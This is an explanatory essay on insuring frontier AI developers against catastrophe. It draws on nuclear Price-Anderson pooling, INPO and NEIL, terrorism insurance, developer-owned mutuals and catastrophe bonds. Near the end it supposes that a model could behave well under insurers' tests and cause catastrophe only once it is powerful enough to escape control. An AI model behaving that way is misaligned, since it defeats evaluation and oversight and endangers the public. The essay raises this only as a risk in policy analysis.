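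A captive is also a poor overseer. Its managers work for the company that wants to release the model, and they are unlikely to delay a launch that the parent's chief executive supports. An ordinary insurer needs a good financial rating to attract customers, but Trout points out that a captive has only one customer and can ignore a downgrade. A captive can buy reinsurance, which brings in outside money and perhaps outside scrutiny, but the reinsurer would face all the problems described above.

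Trout would therefore not let developers use captives to meet a legal duty to insure. He also worries that if the largest companies insured themselves, the smaller ones would not form a pool large enough to attract insurers.

### How American nuclear power pays for accidents

In the 1950s, American utilities were reluctant to build nuclear power stations without affordable insurance, and insurers had almost no accidents to base a price on. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Insurers pooled $60 million of cover for each site, and the government promised up to $500 million more. Congress later shifted most of the government's commitment to the industry.

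The act now pays for harm to the public in this order:

| Who pays | How much |
|---|---|
| American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of insurance companies | The first $500 million |
| The owners of all the country's reactors, including those that had no accident | Up to about $166 million per reactor, or $15.8 billion from 95 reactors |
| Whoever Congress chooses | No fixed amount |

Reactor owners owe their $166 million per reactor only if an accident costs more than ANI's $500 million in coverage. They pay at most about $25 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. A company with ten reactors could owe $1.66 billion for an accident at a competitor's plant, so it has good reason to care how that competitor runs the plant.

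The industry's liability ends at roughly $16 billion. Beyond that, the act commits Congress to review the accident and decide how to compensate people, but it sets aside no money. The Japanese government expects the 2011 Fukushima accident to cost about 15 trillion yen (roughly $100 billion), excluding the work at the plant itself. That is about six times the most the American industry would have to pay.

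Utilities insure their own reactors through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer that they own, because Price-Anderson does not cover damage to the reactors. NEIL covers repairs, decontamination and the cost of buying electricity elsewhere during a long shutdown. Federal rules require most reactor owners to have $1.06 billion of cover for stabilising and cleaning up a reactor after an accident, and NEIL sells considerably more.

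These arrangements have had only one serious test, in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within the pool's limit. The owners of other reactors have never had to pay for an accident under Price-Anderson, so nobody knows how well that part would work.

### Who made American reactors safer?

American reactors became much more reliable after the Three Mile Island accident. A typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by the late 1990s. No American commercial reactor has had a meltdown since the accident. At least four bodies can claim some of the credit.

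The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors, keeps inspectors at every plant and can order a plant to close. After the accident, it imposed many new requirements on equipment, training and emergency planning.

The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within months of the accident. INPO sends teams, which include staff from other utilities, to examine each plant about every two years. It grades the plants and shows the grades to the industry's chief executives, but not to the public.

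NEIL takes INPO's grades into account when it sets premiums, so a bad review can cost a utility money as well as embarrassment.

ANI employs nuclear engineers who inspect the plants it insures. Their findings feed into an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to the premium. Trout reports that this factor correlates with the NRC's reports and one of INPO's safety measures. The correlation suggests that ANI's engineers can tell safer plants from less safe ones, but it does not show that they made any plant safer.

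The timing also counts against giving ANI much credit. Its insurers had covered reactors for more than 20 years before the Three Mile Island meltdown, and most of the improvement came afterwards. NEIL, INPO and the NRC's new rules all began at about the time of the accident and applied to nearly every American reactor, so researchers can't separate their effects by comparing similar plants that had only one of them.

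Premiums alone were probably too small to change much. ANI charges a site with one reactor roughly $1.3 million a year on average, so a 20% surcharge would cost $260,000. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour earns $960,000 a day, so a shutdown of six and a half hours would cost as much as a year of the surcharge. Utilities therefore had a strong commercial reason to avoid faults, whatever their insurers or regulators wanted.

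INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting it to change enough. In 1987 the NRC found that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then sent the utility a scathing assessment, and the utility's top executives left. INPO could explain the management's failings in a way that the utility's directors took seriously, but it succeeded only after the regulator had closed the plant.

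The NRC therefore has the strongest claim, because the others relied on its power to close plants. INPO probably caught problems that rules could not, since experienced operators could spot bad habits at a plant that met every written requirement. NEIL gave INPO's grades some financial weight. ANI mainly made sure there was money for victims, and its cover has shrunk after inflation, from $60 million in 1957, worth about $700 million today, to the current $500 million.

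### Can insurers estimate the chance of a disaster?

Trout's best evidence that insurers can estimate the risk of rare disasters comes from nuclear power. A 1981 study inferred from nuclear premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor's core about once in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The government-commissioned Rasmussen Report estimated once in 20,000. With 100 reactors, the insurers' estimate implies an accident every four years, compared with every 200 years for the government's. According to Trout, a 1992 study of what actually happened found that the insurers' estimate was closer.

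This is impressive, but the comparison was not entirely fair. The Rasmussen Report came out in 1975, four years before the Three Mile Island accident, while the study of premiums came out two years after it, so the insurers may have already taken the accident into account. A premium also covers overheads, profit and a margin for uncertainty, so an estimate based on it may be higher than what insurers believed.

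American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since 1981. At the insurers' rate, they should have had about ten further serious accidents, but they have had none on the scale of Three Mile Island. Either the insurers were too pessimistic or the reactors became much safer, or probably both.

Insurers have done much worse with dangers they had not thought about. Life insurers plan for pandemics and came through Covid-19 fairly well. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not foreseen long lockdowns, and some thought their policies excluded pandemics until courts ruled otherwise. Trout concludes that insurers can price a danger they know about even when they are unsure how likely it is, but can lose ruinous amounts on one that never occurred to them. He would therefore require AI insurers to search systematically for new threats. That should help with dangers researchers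 have already described, such as an AI agent disabling a power grid, but it can't guarantee that anyone will foresee the danger that causes the largest losses.

### A mutual insurer owned by the developers

In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), Trout, Kvist and Dattani propose that frontier developers form a mutual insurer. It would set standards for its members, have them review one another's incidents, and fund shared safety research. This would combine much of what NEIL and INPO do. Courts are slow, and most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers, so an accident may never get a proper technical investigation. An insurer owned by the developers would have reason to find out what went wrong, because all its members would have to pay if it happened again.

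Trout also suggests that developers lend the mutual their engineers, as nuclear companies do with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Google's engineers would be much better able than a general insurer to tell whether Anthropic's tests were serious. A mutual also returns any surplus to its members, so they would benefit if accidents became rarer.

All three proposers work for AIUC, which Kvist and Dattani helped to found. The company could profit if lawmakers decided that AI companies needed specialised insurance. The proposers also have relevant experience. Fortune (2025) reports that Kvist was an early employee of Anthropic and Dattani was chief operating officer of METR.

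The biggest practical difficulty is the small number of frontier developers. Suppose six of them form a mutual, and each has a 1% chance per year of an accident that costs $10 billion. The mutual's expected losses are $600 million a year. If it collected exactly that much each year, it would need almost 17 years to save enough for one accident, but the chance of an accident in the first year alone would be about 6%.

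The members could instead agree to pay after an accident, as reactor owners do. If the developer that caused it could pay nothing, the other five would each owe up to $2 billion. Today's largest developers could probably afford that. But an accident serious enough to bankrupt one of them might also drive away the others' customers and investors, so they would have to pay just as their own finances worsened.

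Shipowners' mutual insurers avoid this problem because they have so many members. Together they cover more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. A collision in Rotterdam is weak evidence about the safety of a ship in Panama. AI developers, by contrast, use similar methods and may have the same hidden faults.

A mutual of competitors could also become a cartel that used safety as an excuse to keep prices high or shut out newcomers. Lawmakers could reduce the danger by requiring the mutual to appoint independent directors, admit any developer that met published standards and let rejected applicants appeal to a regulator. They would also need to settle the antitrust problem that already limits the Frontier Model Forum. Those protections would matter especially if developers could not operate without the mutual's approval.

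### Should the law make developers buy cover?

Developers are unlikely to buy much catastrophic cover voluntarily when premiums are 6% to 10% of the limit, so Trout wants a law to require it. But he warns against requiring every developer and deployer to buy, for example, $100 million of general AI cover. Insurers would probably compete for these customers, exclude the worst disasters and wait to see what claims came in. The law would then create a lot of paperwork and do little about catastrophes.

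His preferred law would apply only to the few companies at the frontier. Each would have to buy at least around $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, including the kinds that insurers now exclude. The insurer would need a high financial rating. The developers could meet the requirement by forming a mutual. If they didn't, the government would make insurance companies form a pool like ANI and sell the developers cover, probably at a higher price.

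If the annual premium were 10% of the limit, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, or 0.4% of sales for a company with OpenAI's revenue. The $2 billion is very little compared with the $131 billion that Anthropic had on hand, so for the largest developers the law would do more to create an overseer than to compensate victims.

The overseer could have a lot of power, though. CSIS describes how the United States and its European allies used insurance against Iran in 2012. Nearly all major oil ports require tankers to have insurance for spills and collisions. Once sanctions cut off that insurance, tankers carrying Iranian oil could no longer unload there, and Iran's exports fell sharply. Similarly, if it were illegal to run a frontier model without insurance, an insurer could stop a developer from running one by refusing to cover it. In practice the insurer would be issuing licences,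 so a developer would need a way to challenge its decisions.

Weil, the law professor who has argued for strong AI liability, would have compulsory insurance pay only after the developer has used up its own assets. Trout describes this as a way to limit moral hazard. If a smaller developer with $5 billion in assets and $10 billion of cover caused $15 billion of damage, it would pay its entire $5 billion before the insurer paid the remaining $10 billion.

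| | Ordinary cover that pays first | Weil's version |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer pays | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| The developer pays | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| If the damage is only $4 billion, the developer pays | Nothing beyond its deductible | $4 billion |

The victims of the larger accident get the same amount either way. But under Weil's version the developer also has to pay for any smaller accident, so it has more reason to prevent one. The insurer would have less reason to help prevent smaller accidents, since it would not be paying for them. If the developer were as rich as Google, the insurer might hardly ever expect to pay.

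Trout came to think that developers' limited assets were not the main problem. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, because both believe that the race for more powerful AI matters far more. If he is right, premiums won't slow them down much either, and the insurer would have to set conditions that they could not avoid by paying more.

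### What happened to terrorism insurance after 2001

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Many insurers then excluded terrorism, and the rest raised their prices steeply. Chicago's O'Hare airport had been paying $125,000 a year for $750 million of terrorism cover. Afterwards, insurers offered it $150 million of cover for $6.9 million, about 276 times the old price per dollar of cover.

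Trout and colleagues fear that an AI disaster could have the same effect on a larger scale. They estimate that a disaster with only about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it caused a slowdown and insurers suddenly stopped covering AI. This worst-case estimate depends on how many businesses would have to stop using AI without insurance. But insurers can withdraw very quickly after one event, as they did in the terrorism insurance market.

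The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which Congress passed in 2002, requires insurers to offer terrorism cover and commits the government to sharing the largest losses. Under the terms Congress set in 2019, the programme applies once the industry's losses exceed $200 million. An insurer with $1 billion in eligible premiums and $1.2 billion in claims would pay the first $200 million, equal to 20% of those premiums. The government would then pay 80% of the rest, or $800 million, and the insurer would pay the other $200 million. The programme does not cover losses above $100 billion a year.

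The act brought terrorism cover back, and in its first two decades the programme did not pay a single claim. The act is a weaker precedent for preventing disasters. The government charges insurers nothing in advance, although it can recover some of its money later through a surcharge on policies. An insurer therefore gets the same free protection however well its customers guard their buildings.

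CSIS wants Congress to prepare a phased federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses, with layers like those of Price-Anderson. It would start with a national database of AI incidents, because nobody can set sensible premiums without one. This order makes sense because developers and insurers would have less reason to find out how large the risk was if the government promised to pay before anyone could measure it.

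### Who should pay for the subsidy?

A free government backstop would subsidise developers, especially the most dangerous ones. But developers may already expect a rescue, since a government would face great pressure to help the victims and might not let a company as important as Google fail. The choice may therefore be whether to leave developers with an unwritten promise they get free or replace it with a written one they pay for.

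Trout suggests that the government charge each developer according to its risk, even for disasters that no private insurer would cover. If experts thought that a developer had a 0.1% annual chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, its fee would be $1 billion a year. Halving that chance would save it $500 million a year. The government could spend the fees on safety or on preparing for disasters.

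The fee is hard to set because experts may disagree about the risk. If one put the chance at 0.01% and another at 1%, the fee could be anywhere between $100 million and $10 billion. The government could survey many experts, including people at the developers, and reward them for honest answers, but developers would still have a strong reason to argue for low figures. A flat fee would avoid this dispute, but Trout thinks funds with flat fees create the worst moral hazard of all. He cites the American oil spill fund, which raises most of its money through a fixed tax on each barrel.

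Investors could take on part of the risk through catastrophe bonds, which AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes for extreme AI losses. Investors might put $1 billion into a trust in return for a high rate of interest. If a disaster described in the bond happened within three years, their money would go towards the damage. Otherwise they would get it back. Because the money would already be in the trust, the payout would not depend on an insurer staying solvent. If the bonds were traded daily, a fall in their price might also warn the public that investors thought a developer was becoming more dangerous.

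A catastrophe bond has to define the disaster in advance. That is fairly easy for an earthquake of a given strength in Tokyo, but much harder for a cyberattack, because investigators may argue for years about how much an AI model helped. The market for these bonds is also worth only tens of billions of dollars, and most of it covers natural disasters.

### Harm that no payment can repair

An insurer with a $2 billion limit loses $2 billion whether a disaster costs $2 billion or $2 trillion. It has good reason to pay for a safeguard that makes such disasters less likely, but no financial reason to pay for one that would only reduce the damage from $2 trillion to $20 billion. Society would gain far more from that reduction than from most of the safeguards insurers do buy.

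No company can insure against human extinction, the extreme case, because nobody would be left to claim or to pay. Trout accepts this but argues that insurance could still help indirectly, because precautions against smaller catastrophes should also reduce the danger of the largest ones. This is plausible for some precautions. Better protection of model weights would make it harder for criminals to steal a model that could shut down hospitals, and for terrorists to steal one that could help them make a weapon that would kill far more people. But a model might behave well in every situation that insurers had tested and cause a catastrophe only once it was powerful enough to escape control.

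Before a utility can start a nuclear reactor, it must have enough insurance and also satisfy the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that the reactor is safe to run. The NRC can shut the reactor down later without waiting for an accident. No permanent American law yet gives an agency similar power over frontier AI models. A mutual insurer could supply the engineers and much of the evidence for such decisions, but its members would still be the companies that wanted to release the models.
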